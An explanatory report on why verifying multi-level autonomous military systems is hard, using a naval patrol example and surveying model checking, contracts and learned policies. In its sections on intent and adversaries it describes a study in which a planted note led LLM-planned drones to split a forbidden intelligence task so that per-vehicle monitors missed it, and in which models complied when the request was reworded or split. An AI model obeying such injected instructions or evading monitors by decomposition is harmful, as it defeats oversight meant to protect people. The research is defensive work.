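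Dennis and colleagues point out other limits. A hybrid automaton is a state machine in which quantities such as speed also change continuously within each state. Model checking is guaranteed to give an answer only for restricted classes of these machines. HyTech and PHAVer, for example, work on linear hybrid automata, which exclude the sines and cosines in the equations for turning. These tools also work poorly on systems that make many separate decisions. KeYmaera, a theorem prover, can give stronger and more general results, but its proofs take time and need highly skilled users.

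### When a neural network steers

A learned steering policy adds another calculation at every step. Listing every input, as Serbinowska and colleagues did for a drone on a small grid, is impractical for a boat in traffic. Neural-network verification works with ranges of inputs instead. An engineer might ask whether the network turns the rudder away from a vessel directly ahead for every distance below 400 m and every speed up to 16 m/s.

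The simplest method passes the ranges through the network one layer at a time, which is fast but can lose information. Suppose a network has one neuron, *h* = max(0, *x*), and the output *y* = *h* − *x*. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h* equals *x* and the output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the ranges records that *h* and *x* are each between 0 and 1, but not that they are equal, so it computes a range of −1 to 1 for *y*. If *y* is the rudder angle, the verifier cannot confirm that the boat keeps straight.

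A more precise method divides the problem into cases. A neuron of this type either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once every neuron's case is fixed, the network is a linear formula. But 50 neurons can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10¹⁵. A good verifier rules out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

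Even an exact result about the network covers only the rudder command. To prove the distance rule, engineers have to combine the network with the boat's equations of motion and calculate the positions the boat can reach after each command. They have to repeat this calculation for each of the 1,200 steering actions in ten minutes, and each repetition can add positions that the boat can't actually reach. A proof is therefore more realistic for a turn lasting a few seconds than for the whole pursuit of a contact.

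### Estimating the chance of a collision

The wheel loader avoids collisions by treating its planned route as attractive and obstacles as repulsive. Gu checked its driving in two ways. The first was to model the movement on a grid so that UPPAAL could search every state. The largest search, for a rule about finishing on time, covered 590,326 states in 37 seconds.

The grid model revealed a fault. If two vehicles meet head-on along the same line, they push each other back until they are far enough apart for their routes to pull them together again, and this can continue forever. The boat that alternates between its contact and the trawler fails in the same way.

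A grid leaves out acceleration and turning, so Gu also built a continuous model. Most properties of such a model cannot be decided by a general algorithm, so Gu used statistical model checking, which runs the model many times with random events and estimates how often it meets the specification. The simulated site had five fixed obstacles, two that moved on set courses, and one that appeared unexpectedly.

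After 36 runs, the estimated probability of avoiding every collision was at least 0.90, with 95% confidence. The exact lower bound, 0.9026, matches 36 runs without a collision. This result is compatible with a collision in almost one run in ten, which would be unacceptable near people. About 3,700 collision-free runs would raise the bound to 0.999, and simulated runs are cheap compared with voyages at sea.

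Random runs can also miss a rare fault such as the head-on meeting, so the two checks are more useful together than either alone.

The next table sets out what each method assumes about the other levels.

| Level | Method | What it proves | What it assumes about the other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from the operational or tactical level | Logical rules and rehearsal of every path | The order is well formed and gives a next step for every ending | The vehicle performs each goal as described and correctly reports how it ended |
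| Tactical: rational agent | Program model checking | The agent makes the right choices given its beliefs | Reports from below are true, and the vehicles carry out their tasks |
| Tactical: planner | Timed automata | The plan meets its deadlines and avoids known obstacles | The vehicles drive and work at the speeds in the model |
| Tactical: fuzzy controller | Model checking of the rules | The outputs stay within limits for every input | Other programs calculate the inputs correctly and obey the outputs |
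| Vehicle: steering | Reachability analysis, with neural-network verification for a learned policy | The vehicle stays out of the forbidden region for a set period | Orders from above stay within the range that the analysis covers |
| Vehicle: collision avoidance | Statistical model checking | The probability of a collision is below a bound, at a stated confidence | The level above supplies routes like those in the simulation |

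## Why does adding levels make verification harder?

A proof about one level usually depends on assumptions about the others. Engineers could avoid most of these assumptions by verifying the whole chain of command as one system, but as levels are added, the number of states soon makes this impossible. If they verify each level separately, they have to show that the assumptions hold in the finished system. There are eight main causes of difficulty. Researchers have proved some of them mathematically and measured others in experiments, but only argument and examples support the rest.

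| Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The states of the parts multiply | Proved and measured |
| An upper level plans with a simplified picture of the levels below | Measured in a wargame, otherwise argued |
| An upper level puts lower levels in situations their tests did not include | Argued |
| Replacing one level voids evidence about the others | Measured for performance in simulated air combat, argued for safety |
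| Levels differ in time scale and mathematics | Proved for some types of model, otherwise argued |
| Every level can obey its orders while the commander's intent fails | Proved possible and measured in simulation |
| Lost communications and changes of authority alter the hierarchy | Measured in simulation for lost reports, argued for changes of authority |
| An adversary looks for the worst case | Proved in a small model and tested on language models, otherwise argued |

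### States multiply

The state of the six-boat patrol is a combination of the states of all its parts. Suppose that a model gives each boat 1,000 states, which cover its approximate position, speed and heading. Each group controller has 64 possible task assignments, and the planner has 10 ways to divide the sea. The joint model has

1,000⁶ × 64² × 10 ≈ 4.1 × 10²² states.

A model checker that searched a million states per second would need about 1.3 billion years to visit them all. If engineers check the parts separately, there are only

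6 × 1,000 + 2 × 64 + 10 = 6,138 states,

which would take less than a hundredth of a second.

In practice, the joint search usually takes less computation, because many combinations are unreachable and some tools can process large sets of states together. But the growth is hard to avoid. A seventh boat multiplies the number of states in the joint model by 4,000 (1,000 states for the boat times four possible tasks), while it adds only 1,192 states to the separate checks. The same problem arose in Gu's model checker with only four wheel loaders.

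Together, the boats multiply the number of states in the patrol by 10¹⁸, compared with 4,096 for the two group controllers and 10 for the planner. The number of vehicles acting at the same time is therefore a bigger problem than the number of levels above them.

### Nesting is cheap, but parallel operation is expensive

The theory of hierarchical, or nested, state machines supports this distinction. *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines*, by Alur and Yannakakis, uses a digital clock as an example. The top machine has 24 states, one for each hour. Each hour contains the same 60-state machine for minutes, and each minute contains the same 60-state machine for seconds. The nested description has 24 + 60 + 60 = 144 states, but the equivalent ordinary machine has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400.

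Alur and Yannakakis proved that a model checker can find out whether a nested machine ever reaches a forbidden state without expanding it:

1. The algorithm searches from the starting state. When it comes to a state that contains a smaller machine, it searches that machine too.
2. It records which of the smaller machine's exits it can reach.
3. When it meets the same smaller machine again, it uses the record instead of repeating the search.

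Verification time grows in proportion to the size of the nested description, provided that each smaller machine has only one entry point. This helps when verifying a single boat whose mission consists of tasks made up of smaller tasks.

Some requirements are more expensive to check. If the specification is in computation tree logic, which can describe what must remain possible, the time grows with

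*K* × 2^(*f* × *d*)

where *K* is the size of the nested machine, *f* is the length of the specification and *d* is the largest number of exits from any smaller machine. Exits matter because whether a boat can still get home may depend on what happens after its current task ends. The algorithm may therefore need a separate copy of the task for each combination of possibilities. With a specification of length 4, the second factor is 16 for one exit and 4,096 for three. A "follow" task could easily have three exits: the contact leaves the area, fuel runs low, or a new order arrives. Conditions for reporting back are useful to a commander, but each one that ends a task adds an exit.

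Verification takes even more computation when nested machines run in parallel. *Hierarchical State Machines* (Yannakakis, 2000) and *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines* (Alur, 2003) summarise the results for deciding whether a system can reach a forbidden state.

| System | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| One ordinary machine | Time proportional to its size |
| One nested machine, with one entry to each smaller machine | Time proportional to the nested description |
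| Several ordinary machines in parallel | PSPACE-complete |
| Several nested machines in parallel that interact only at their top levels | PSPACE-complete |
| Nested and parallel machines combined in any way | EXPSPACE-complete |

A PSPACE-complete problem needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the description, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. For an EXPSPACE-complete problem, the memory needed also grows exponentially.

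Alur explains where the extra cost comes from. If no machine has more than *k* states, no more than *d* machines run side by side in one place, and the structure is *m* layers deep, then the number of states grows at most in proportion to

*k*^(*d*^*m*).

With *k* = 10 and *d* = 3, this expression is 1,000 for one layer, a billion for two and 10²⁷ for three. Each added layer multiplies the exponent by three, so depth does matter when every layer can contain machines that run in parallel.

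Yannakakis warns that the worst-case results may be too pessimistic. The proofs use short descriptions that reuse the same part to create exponentially many parallel machines, which may be unrealistic. For example, a navy with six boats has six steering programs, however compactly an engineer describes them.

The fourth row of the table is the most useful for a designer. The patrol would fit this row if the two groups ran in parallel and interacted only through their group controllers. Collision avoidance breaks this condition because when boats from different groups meet at the boundary between their areas, their steering programs react directly to each other.

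A language model at the top level can make the verification problem impossible to solve in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an agent that can write and run programs. Suppose the planner starts a program that searches for a patrol plan, and the planner sends a forbidden order as soon as the program finishes. To predict whether the planner will send the order, a checker has to predict whether the program will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, the problem becomes solvable but is still PSPACE-complete.

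This theorem rules out a checker that works for every such agent, but it does not prevent engineers from verifying a more restricted agent. If the planner can only choose one of the 10 area divisions, engineers can check all 10.

### A simplified picture of the level below

An upper level cannot account for every rudder angle when it plans, so it uses a simplified model of its subordinates. The planner might assume that a boat can always travel 9 km in ten minutes, which is about right at 30 knots. In heavy seas the boat might manage only 20 knots, or about 6 km in that time. If a contact then appears 8 km from the nearest boat, the patrol will break the ten-minute rule even if the group controller assigns the follow task immediately and the boat steers perfectly. A proof about the planner that used the same speed assumption would not reveal the problem.

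The engineers could make the planner assume the lowest possible speed. If that is 15 knots, a boat can cover about 4.6 km in ten minutes, half as far as before. The circle it can guard has only a quarter of the area, so the navy might need about four times as many boats. A cautious assumption therefore makes verification easier, but the need for more boats gives designers a reason to use an optimistic one.

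Dennis and colleagues point out that simplified pictures are necessary because a control system works with exact coordinates, while a reasoning program may need to know only whether a vehicle is close enough to its intended position. They worry that assumptions about the real world can be buried so deeply in a model that neither its users nor its builders notice them. In the patrol, "close enough" might mean within 100 m, which would be fine for dividing the sea into areas but useless for keeping 200 m from a trawler.

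Black's wargame measured this kind of error in the upper levels' predictions of how well lower-level behaviours would score, but it did not test safety. The argument for this cause therefore still depends mostly on examples like the slow boat.

### Situations that the tests did not include

The upper level also determines which situations the lower levels face. Suppose a steering policy breaks the distance rule on 0.1% of voyages in open water and 10% of voyages in crowded water. The navy runs 300 trial voyages, only three of them in crowded water. It has about a 54% chance of seeing no breaches, and would then conclude with 95% confidence that the policy fails on fewer than about 1% of voyages.

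If 1% of voyages in service are also in crowded water, this is correct, because the true rate is about 0.2%. But a group controller that often assigns contacts near fishing grounds might put 30% of voyages in crowded water. The rate would then rise to about 3.1%, more than 15 times as high, even though the steering policy is the same.

Testing every situation takes many trials. Yannakakis describes two ways to test a nested machine: engineers can test each transition of a smaller machine once, or test it in every context in which the larger machine uses it. The first method takes fewer tests but assumes that the same part will probably work the same way elsewhere, which Yannakakis notes isn't guaranteed. For one of the boats, 64 task assignments and 10 area divisions give 640 contexts, so repeating 300 trial voyages in each would take 192,000 voyages.

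The less demanding method works for the digital clock because the seconds pass the same way at every hour. It is riskier for a steering policy, because the policy's inputs depend on the context. A boat that has just been blocking a contact starts its next task at a different speed and closer to other vessels than one that has been patrolling. Hösch and colleagues suspected that such switches limited their game-playing teams, but they did not measure the effect.

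### Replacing one level

If the navy installs a new group controller, its old evidence about the other levels may no longer apply. The steering policy was safe in trials with the old controller's orders, but the new controller may send boats into crowded water more often. The planner may also be designed for boats that start moving within a minute of a detection, while the new controller takes three minutes to choose. A boat travelling at 30 knots could have covered 1.9 km in the extra two minutes.

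Suppose a proof shows that the steering program obeys the distance rule whatever order it receives. That proof still holds after the change if the interface stays the same. Trial results cover only the orders that occurred in the trial, which gives proof an important practical advantage over testing in a system that changes often.

The number of combinations to test also grows. Two types of aircraft and five suppliers of mission software make ten pairings. Each new version of one supplier's software adds two more, and each new version of an aircraft's flight software adds at least five. The US Air Force wants to move mission software between aircraft in hours, but that saves little time if testing each new pairing takes months.

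One possible shortcut is to prove that the new program can do only what the old one could. Yannakakis calls this the inclusion problem. For two nested machines, it is PSPACE-complete if they are deterministic, meaning that each input leads to at most one next state, and EXPSPACE-complete otherwise. If the machines also contain parallel parts, the memory required can grow doubly exponentially. A retrained neural network would probably fail this check anyway, because training can change its output for almost every input.

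In the May 2025 air-combat experiment by Selmonaj and colleagues, changing only the commander altered the win rate by up to about 15 percentage points. Safety might change as much, but the experiment did not test this.

### Different clocks and different mathematics

The levels of the patrol work at very different speeds. If the planner divides the sea every two hours, a group controller that chooses once a minute makes 120 choices between plans, and a boat that steers twice a second takes 14,400 steering actions. A single model of all the levels would need time steps short enough for steering and would have to cover the full two hours. If a reachability calculation overestimates how far the boat could have moved by 1 cm at each step, the error grows to 144 m after two hours, which is most of the 200 m limit.

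*GURU* (2026), a design for groups of autonomous aircraft, accepts these differences. A slow planning layer chooses a course of action, a faster layer turns it into short movements, and a navigation layer carries them out. *GURU* argues that no single controller should do all this at one rate or with the same information. Written rules apply across the layers, such as a rule that each choice must stay in force for a minimum time. These rules help connect the layers, but each rule has to be correct for every layer.

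The levels also differ in their mathematics. A planner compares alternatives, a group controller follows logical rules, and a steering program depends on equations of motion. Hybrid automata can model both logic and movement, but model checking is guaranteed to give an answer only for restricted classes of them. Dennis and colleagues' approach leaves out most of the continuous movement, and methods designed for control systems usually simplify the decisions. An engineer who uses both still has to connect the two proofs.

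Some research projects deliberately cover only part of the stack. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a chain from an operator's goals to tasks, waypoints, and commands for thrusters and reaction wheels. It addresses how to verify reasoning and acting, and leaves the other functions of an autonomous spacecraft to future work.

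LAAS, a French research laboratory, has gone further towards a common model. According to its *Decisional Architectures* page, LAAS's software automatically generates formal models of robot components and of the skills that combine them. Engineers can use these models for model checking before a mission and monitoring during it. In one experiment, a drone's onboard computer used such a model to control the drone 10,000 times per second. Even so, LAAS lists two unsolved problems that matter for military systems: making the formal models of different components work together, and verifying learned models.

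### Every order obeyed, but the intent lost

Suppose the commander wants the patrol to watch a neutral port without appearing to blockade it. Six contacts wait near the harbour entrance, and the group controllers assign one boat to each. Every boat stays 200 m from neutral vessels and follows its contact in time. From the shore, the six naval boats across the harbour entrance look like a blockade. Each program has carried out its orders, but the patrol has not met the commander's intent.

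If the navy never wrote down a rule about blockades, this is a failure of validation. But suppose it adds a rule allowing no more than three boats within 2 km of the entrance. If each of the two groups sends three boats, every boat and both group controllers can still pass their own checks. Only a program with information about both groups can detect that there are six boats near the entrance.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves, using two agents and three capabilities, that combining safe parts can produce an unsafe whole. One agent has capability A, the other has capability B, and the forbidden capability C becomes possible only when A and B are combined. For example, one boat might have a vessel's exact position and another its identity, and together they would have enough information to target it.

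Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on a related verification method, but the proof is short enough for readers to check. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new. The paper's practical claim is that checking components separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole, which is true if engineers check nothing else. But they can also list the smallest forbidden combinations of capabilities and check whether the components' combined capabilities include any of them, though Spera shows that finding those combinations can be computationally hard.

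Franco and Gershenson also prove that individually safe agents can behave unsafely as a group. These theorems show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

An experiment by Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, shows it happening in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Language models planned the actions of three aircraft and one ground vehicle. Their orders forbade them to put together a complete intelligence profile of a protected site without approval. The researchers planted a note among the mission data that told the vehicles to divide the collection between them:

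- The first aircraft recorded the site's coordinates.
- The second took images.
- The third collected information about communications.
- The ground vehicle mapped the access routes.

The monitors on the four vehicles reported no violations because each action was permitted on its own. But there were three violations at the mission level: the vehicles had gathered the complete profile, exceeded their shared limit on radio transmissions, and sent one aircraft into a sensitive zone without authorisation.

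In a related test, the group had to send 1,200 bytes in total, but the limits were 500 bytes per vehicle and 900 for the whole group. If the group had two vehicles, each would have to send 600 bytes, and their own monitors would detect the breach. With four vehicles, each would send only 300 bytes and pass, although the group would still be 300 bytes over its limit.

Kekatos and colleagues designed both the attacks and the mission-level monitor that detected them. The experiment is good evidence that checks on individual vehicles can miss a violation by the group, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen on real missions.

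### When the chain of command changes

A proof about two groups of three boats assumes that the groups stay the same. Suppose the planner moves a boat from group A to group B. If A's controller doesn't receive the message, both controllers may send the boat orders. If B's controller doesn't receive it, the boat may get no orders from either. Each boat may be counted as a member by A's controller, B's, both, or neither, so six boats give 4⁶ = 4,096 arrangements. A proof about the original groups covers only one of these. Including them all would increase the joint model from about 4.1 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁶ states.

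Lost reports create a similar problem even when nobody changes the groups. If a boat stops following a contact and its report does not get through, the group controller may keep counting the contact as followed. The controller's decisions can all be correct given the information it has.

Kekatos and colleagues measured this effect on an ordinary central monitor. With every report available, it detected all three violations. It missed one when the researchers removed a single report about images, and missed two when they jammed one vehicle. In both cases it gave an all-clear for the violations it missed.

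They also ran 500 randomised missions and removed one essential report from each. The central monitor wrongly cleared the mission every time. The test's design guaranteed this result, because detecting the violation required four pieces of information and the monitor had received only three. The experiment does not show how often reports would be lost at sea.

Designers usually add a default action for lost communications. GURU, for example, rejects a choice if too few aircraft are active or connected, and switches to a defined fallback when no normal choice remains. In the patrol, a boat might return to harbour after five minutes without orders. That could be safe for one boat, but if all six lose contact at once, they all return and leave the sea unwatched. The default action therefore needs to be verified for the whole patrol as well as for each boat.

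### An opponent who looks for the worst case

An average over random voyages is a poor guide to how the patrol will perform against an enemy. Suppose the patrol keeps the ten-minute rule on 9,999 of 10,000 simulated voyages. On the remaining voyage, four contacts happen to appear far apart in one group's area, and three boats cannot follow them all. An enemy who learns of this weakness can send four boats far apart every time.

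Having several levels gives an enemy more ways to cause such a failure. In an area 20 km across, a decoy could draw all three boats towards the eastern edge before the real intruder enters from the west. The boats would be too far away to reach the intruder in ten minutes, even though the group controller and steering programs had worked as designed. An enemy who knows the five-minute rule for lost communications could instead jam the radio for five minutes, which would send every boat home.

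Model checking is well suited to this kind of problem because it searches for the worst case. For example, it found how a target could escape Serbinowska and colleagues' searching drone. But that check covered a small grid, and the search gets harder as the system grows.

An obvious attack can be a misleading test of a language model. Kekatos and colleagues report a separate study that tested several versions of their planted instructions on seven models. Weaker open models complied. The strongest commercially hosted models refused the request when it was stated openly, but complied when the researchers reworded it or split it into harmless-looking pieces. A navy that had tested only the openly stated request would have seen those models refuse it and wrongly concluded that they were safe.

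### Does dividing the problem make it easier?

Many engineers argue that hierarchy makes verification easier because it divides a large problem into small ones. Dennis and colleagues agree because separate checks are, in their view, simpler and reusable, and engineers can choose a suitable tool for each part. They also argue that separation makes assumptions about the real world easier to find than in a single large model.

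Hierarchy makes verification easier in some cases. The algorithm by Alur and Yannakakis is fast because it uses the nested structure. Alur, Grosu and McDougall built on the same idea in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Hierarchic Reactive Machines*, with search methods that work directly on a hierarchical design. Ernest and colleagues also benefited from building their game controller from small blocks.

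GURU cites an experiment by Studt and Schildbach (2025) as further support. A learned upper level chose targets, and conventional controllers below it calculated movements that the vehicles could perform. In the benchmark, this arrangement was safer than a single learned controller. This result doesn't show that the arrangement was easier to verify, since a system can behave more safely without becoming easier to verify.

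Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a hierarchy with different alternatives. A system with three levels is harder to verify than any one of its levels alone, because engineers also have to check how the levels work together. But the fair comparison is often with one large program that controls all six boats. Engineers would have to verify that program over the same 10¹⁸ combinations of boat states, with no internal boundaries at which to divide them.

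Even one good boundary can greatly reduce verification time. If the two groups never affect each other, engineers can check each one separately under all 10 area divisions. Each group then has 1,000³ × 64 × 10 = 6.4 × 10¹¹ states. At a million states per second, the two checks would take about 15 days in total instead of 1.3 billion years.

That saving disappears if boats from the two groups have to avoid each other near the boundary. The engineers could prevent this by keeping the areas far enough apart, but they would then have to leave a strip of sea unwatched or add boats to cover it.

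Whether checking the parts separately works also depends on the requirement. It works well for the distance rule if the steering program can keep clear of neutral vessels whatever order it receives. If all six boats use the same program, one check of 1,000 states covers them all. The ten-minute rule depends on all three levels at once, so engineers could check all 6,138 states of the separate parts and still not know whether a boat will reach the contact in time.

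## When do guarantees about the parts hold for the whole?

To verify the ten-minute rule by checking the patrol's parts separately, engineers have to state in each part's specification what that part relies on its neighbours to do, and then check that the neighbours do it.

### A contract between a group controller and a boat

An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption *A* about a component's surroundings and a guarantee *G* about the component's behavior. The component meets the contract if it satisfies *G* in all surroundings that satisfy *A*. The contract requires nothing of the component in other surroundings.

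For the ten-minute rule, the navy could write these two contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Group controller | When a boat detects a contact, a free boat is within 5 km of it and stays there for the next minute | Within one minute of detection, it orders a boat within 5 km to follow the contact, and it leaves the order in force |
| Boat | The order names a contact within 5 km that travels at no more than 10 knots, and the order stays in force | It has the contact within sensor range nine minutes after the order |

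The boat's guarantee is realistic. At 30 knots, it gains about 617 m per minute on a contact fleeing at 10 knots, so it closes the 5 km gap in 8.1 minutes, which leaves almost a minute for turning and accelerating.

The engineers then have four things to check:

1. The group controller meets its contract.
2. The boat meets its contract.
3. Every assumption in one contract follows from a guarantee in the other, or from a condition that the engineers state for the whole patrol.
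4. Together, the guarantees imply the ten-minute rule. Here, one minute plus nine minutes is ten.

Step 2 would probably fail at first, because a neutral vessel may lie across the boat's course and the distance rule would then make the boat go round it. One trawler would delay the boat by only a few seconds, but a fishing fleet could use up the spare minute, so the boat's contract needs another assumption about traffic.

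Step 3 shows which assumptions remain. The planner has to ensure that a free boat is always near enough, so it needs a contract of its own. Nothing in the patrol can guarantee that contacts will travel at 10 knots or less, so that becomes an assumption of the whole system, and a smuggler in a fast motorboat will break it. The contracts do not solve this problem, but they make the assumption explicit so that the navy can decide whether to accept it.

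### Promises that depend on each other

Contracts can go wrong when two components each rely on the other. Suppose the group controller is guaranteed to send an order if the boat reports that it is ready, and the boat is guaranteed to report that it is ready if the controller sends an order. Both programs can satisfy their contracts while waiting forever, because neither assumption ever becomes true. The fact that each guarantee supplies the other's assumption therefore doesn't prove that the boat will report or that the controller will send the order.

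The contracts are *r* ⇒ *o* and *o* ⇒ *r*, where *r* means that the boat reports and *o* means that the controller sends an order. Both contracts hold when neither event happens, so they do not prove that either one will.

Circular reasoning about components can be sound if each guarantee depends only on what the other components have already done. Suppose two boats are each guaranteed to stay on their own side of a line for one more second, provided that the other has stayed on its side until now. If both start on the correct side, both stay there for the first second, and therefore for the next, and so on. This reasoning works for rules about what must never happen. A rule that something must eventually happen needs one component to act without waiting for the other, so the navy should have the controller send its order within a minute whether or not the boat has reported.

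Engineers can also avoid circular reasoning by verifying components in a suitable order. Holloway and Kumar (2007), in *DEPSCOR*, verified the mission software of an uncrewed survey submarine this way for the US Office of Naval Research. The software has three levels, all within the vehicle level of a chain of command. Coordinators run the whole mission, operation controllers carry out segments of it such as launching, and behaviour controllers handle skills such as steering.

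The researchers started by verifying the lowest-level modules. For each module, they replaced the modules above it with a small "driver" that issues only the relevant commands, and those below it with a "stub" that gives only the relevant responses. The module that surfaces to take a GPS position also uses the launch module on the same level, so they verified the launch module first and then replaced it with a stub.

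The model checker UPPAAL found two errors in the GPS module. In one state the module could not respond to an order to abort the mission, and elsewhere it sent an abort signal when it should have reported that steering was complete. Holloway and Kumar claim that engineers can correct one module without verifying the others again, but this is true only if the stub still describes the corrected module. They also warn that replacing modules with simpler ones can hide failures that appear only when the real modules run together, and they recommend simulating the complete system as well.

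### A person as one of the components

A chain of command also includes people, and a contract can describe the human behavior that the software depends on. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) studied a pilot and a software copilot in a simulated air taxi. It represented the team in AADL, a standard language for describing a system's components and their connections. The AGREE tool attaches contracts to the components and uses a model checker to test whether the contracts imply the whole team's requirements.

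In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS unreliable. The copilot compares three position sensors, warns the pilot about any that disagrees with both of the others, and recommends a replacement. The main contracts are:

- **Pilot:** after every warning, respond with "agree" or "disagree".
- **Copilot:** keep using the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available.

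From these, AGREE proved nine properties of the team. One is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

The researchers then checked whether the real copilot program met its contract. They translated its rules into the language of nuXmv, the model checker that BehaVerify also uses, and ran 50 queries. The whole process uncovered nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. The most important error was that the copilot did not check whether the replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. The copilot's contract required this check, so the team proof relied on a check that the program did not perform. This mismatch arose partly because the researchers had written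 the program and the contracts in parallel.

The pilot's contract is harder to check. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose a requirement on a person as an engineer can on a program, and they suggest testing the expected behaviour in a simulator. They leave for future work the case of a pilot who responds late or not at all. Military systems that need a commander's approval have the same problem, because a busy commander may not reply.

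### Beliefs in one proof, deadlines in another

Some requirements combine properties that no single tool handles well. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) addresses such requirements for a platoon, a line of road vehicles that automatically follow a human-driven leader. Each following vehicle has a rational agent that decides when to join or leave. A program model checker can check the agents' beliefs from their code, but it can't check deadlines and is too slow for a whole platoon. UPPAAL can check the deadlines but doesn't handle beliefs.

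The researchers therefore divided each requirement into a part about agents, *φ*ₐ, and a part about time, *φ*ₜ. Their theorem states that a platoon satisfies both parts if:

- each agent's real code satisfies *φ*ₐ when messages and sensor readings may arrive at any time, and
- a timed model of the whole platoon satisfies *φ*ₜ when a simple automaton with the same inputs and outputs replaces each agent.

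An agent that behaves correctly when messages can arrive at any time also behaves correctly when they arrive only at the times the real system allows. Each belief belongs to one agent, so the results about separate agents can be combined. The agents' reasoning takes almost no time, so replacing them with simpler automata does not change the timing. The proof would fail for a requirement that mixes beliefs and timing, such as "the vehicle believes that it will finish within five seconds".

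Joining the platoon shows how the results fit together. The first check proved that a vehicle starts to change lane only if it believes the leader has agreed. The second proved that the leader agrees only after a neighbouring vehicle has opened a gap. If that belief can come only from a genuine message from the leader, no vehicle changes lane without a gap.

An agent check took around 12 hours, while UPPAAL took less than three seconds to check each property of a leader and three followers. UPPAAL also proved that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds if each manoeuvre takes its assumed time, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change.

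Kamali and colleagues built the timed model by hand, so a mistake in it could invalidate the result. They did not verify the controllers that steer the vehicles and set their speed. They also omitted the procedures for late messages, because adding them made the agent too large for the model checker to verify any property. Radio jamming makes these procedures especially important in a military system. A later paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), extends modular verification to spatial properties.

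### A theorem for learned policies

Contracts usually promise that something always happens, but a learned policy may succeed only 99% of the time. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) develops probabilistic contracts for such policies. The extended version, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), also covers policies that observe only part of their surroundings.

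Each policy belongs to a subsystem *c*, which is an option with a deadline and a goal. The option's start set becomes the entry conditions, *I*. A time limit of *T* steps and a set of exit conditions, *F*, replace the stop condition. The subsystem's specification is that, from every state in *I*, the policy reaches *F* within *T* steps with probability at least *p*.

If any exit condition of one subsystem is an entry condition of another, all of the first subsystem's exit conditions must also be entry conditions of the second. For a boat, if "approach" can end at any speed up to 20 knots, "keep station" must be able to start at any of those speeds. Otherwise, an approach could succeed but leave the boat in a state that the next subsystem cannot handle.

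The researchers then build a high-level model of the mission. It combines states into one if the same subsystems can start in them, and adds a goal state and a failure state. Starting subsystem *c* leads to its exit with probability *p* and to the failure state with probability 1 − *p*. An upper-level policy *μ* chooses which subsystem to start next. The model leaves out everything that happens inside a subsystem, so it is small enough for standard planning algorithms.

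Theorem 1 connects the model to reality. If every subsystem succeeds with at least its probability *p* from every one of its entry conditions, then

P(the real system reaches the goal) ≥ P(the model reaches the goal)

for any upper-level policy *μ*. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take one route through the model that reaches the goal. Its probability is the product of the probabilities that *μ* chooses each subsystem and that the subsystem succeeds.
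2. Collect all the real runs that follow this route. They start in the same place as the model, so the two probabilities are equal at first.
3. Suppose the real runs are at least as likely as the model's route up to some point. The next subsystem starts from one of its entry conditions, and from any of these it succeeds with probability at least *p*. The real runs are therefore still at least as likely after this subsystem.
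4. Repeat step 3 until the route reaches the goal.
5. Add up the routes. No real run belongs to two of them, so the inequality also holds for the total.

Step 3 is the reason an average success rate is not enough. The real system may start a subsystem from its worst entry condition every time, so *p* has to be a lower bound on the success rate from that condition too.

### From a mission target to subtask targets

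The high-level model can also divide a mission target among the subsystems. An optimisation program looks for the smallest total of the probabilities *p* that still lets some plan meet the target. For five subtasks in a row and a target of 95%, the product of the five probabilities must be at least 0.95. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so each subtask needs

0.95^(1/5) = 98.98%.

Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the algorithm trains the subsystem furthest below its target, estimates its new success rate and recalculates the targets. If a subsystem uses up its training budget, its latest success rate becomes the upper limit for its target, and the program has to find a plan that doesn't require a higher rate.

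Neary and colleagues tested the method in a labyrinth with pools of lava, where each subtask was to cross one room. The system had to reach the goal with at least 95% probability. In the simplest version, the agent moves on a grid and one action in ten goes wrong. The algorithm first chose the shortest route, which has four subtasks and passes the lava. The policy for one room needed a 97% success rate but had reached only 88% after 500,000 training steps. The algorithm then switched to a longer route with five subtasks and a target of about 99% for each. The policies on this route met the target.

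Training took fewer than two million steps in total, compared with about 30 million for a single policy that learned the whole task. The researchers say this comparison is unfair because they gave their system the entry and exit conditions in advance. Military engineers often know such conditions, since an order usually names a starting point and a destination.

In a harder version, the agent saw only a small image of its immediate surroundings. The policy for the difficult room reached 94%, and the model predicted 91% for the whole route, so the algorithm again chose the longer route. In another version, the system rolled a ball through a labyrinth with realistic physics. The system met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy still had not met it after more than 13 million.

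The last experiment is the most relevant to forces that often change their missions. The researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. They trained three subsystems for the first labyrinth, and the second needed only one more. By the fourth, the system already had every policy it needed. Before the system had taken a step there, the model predicted that the combined policies would meet the 95% target.

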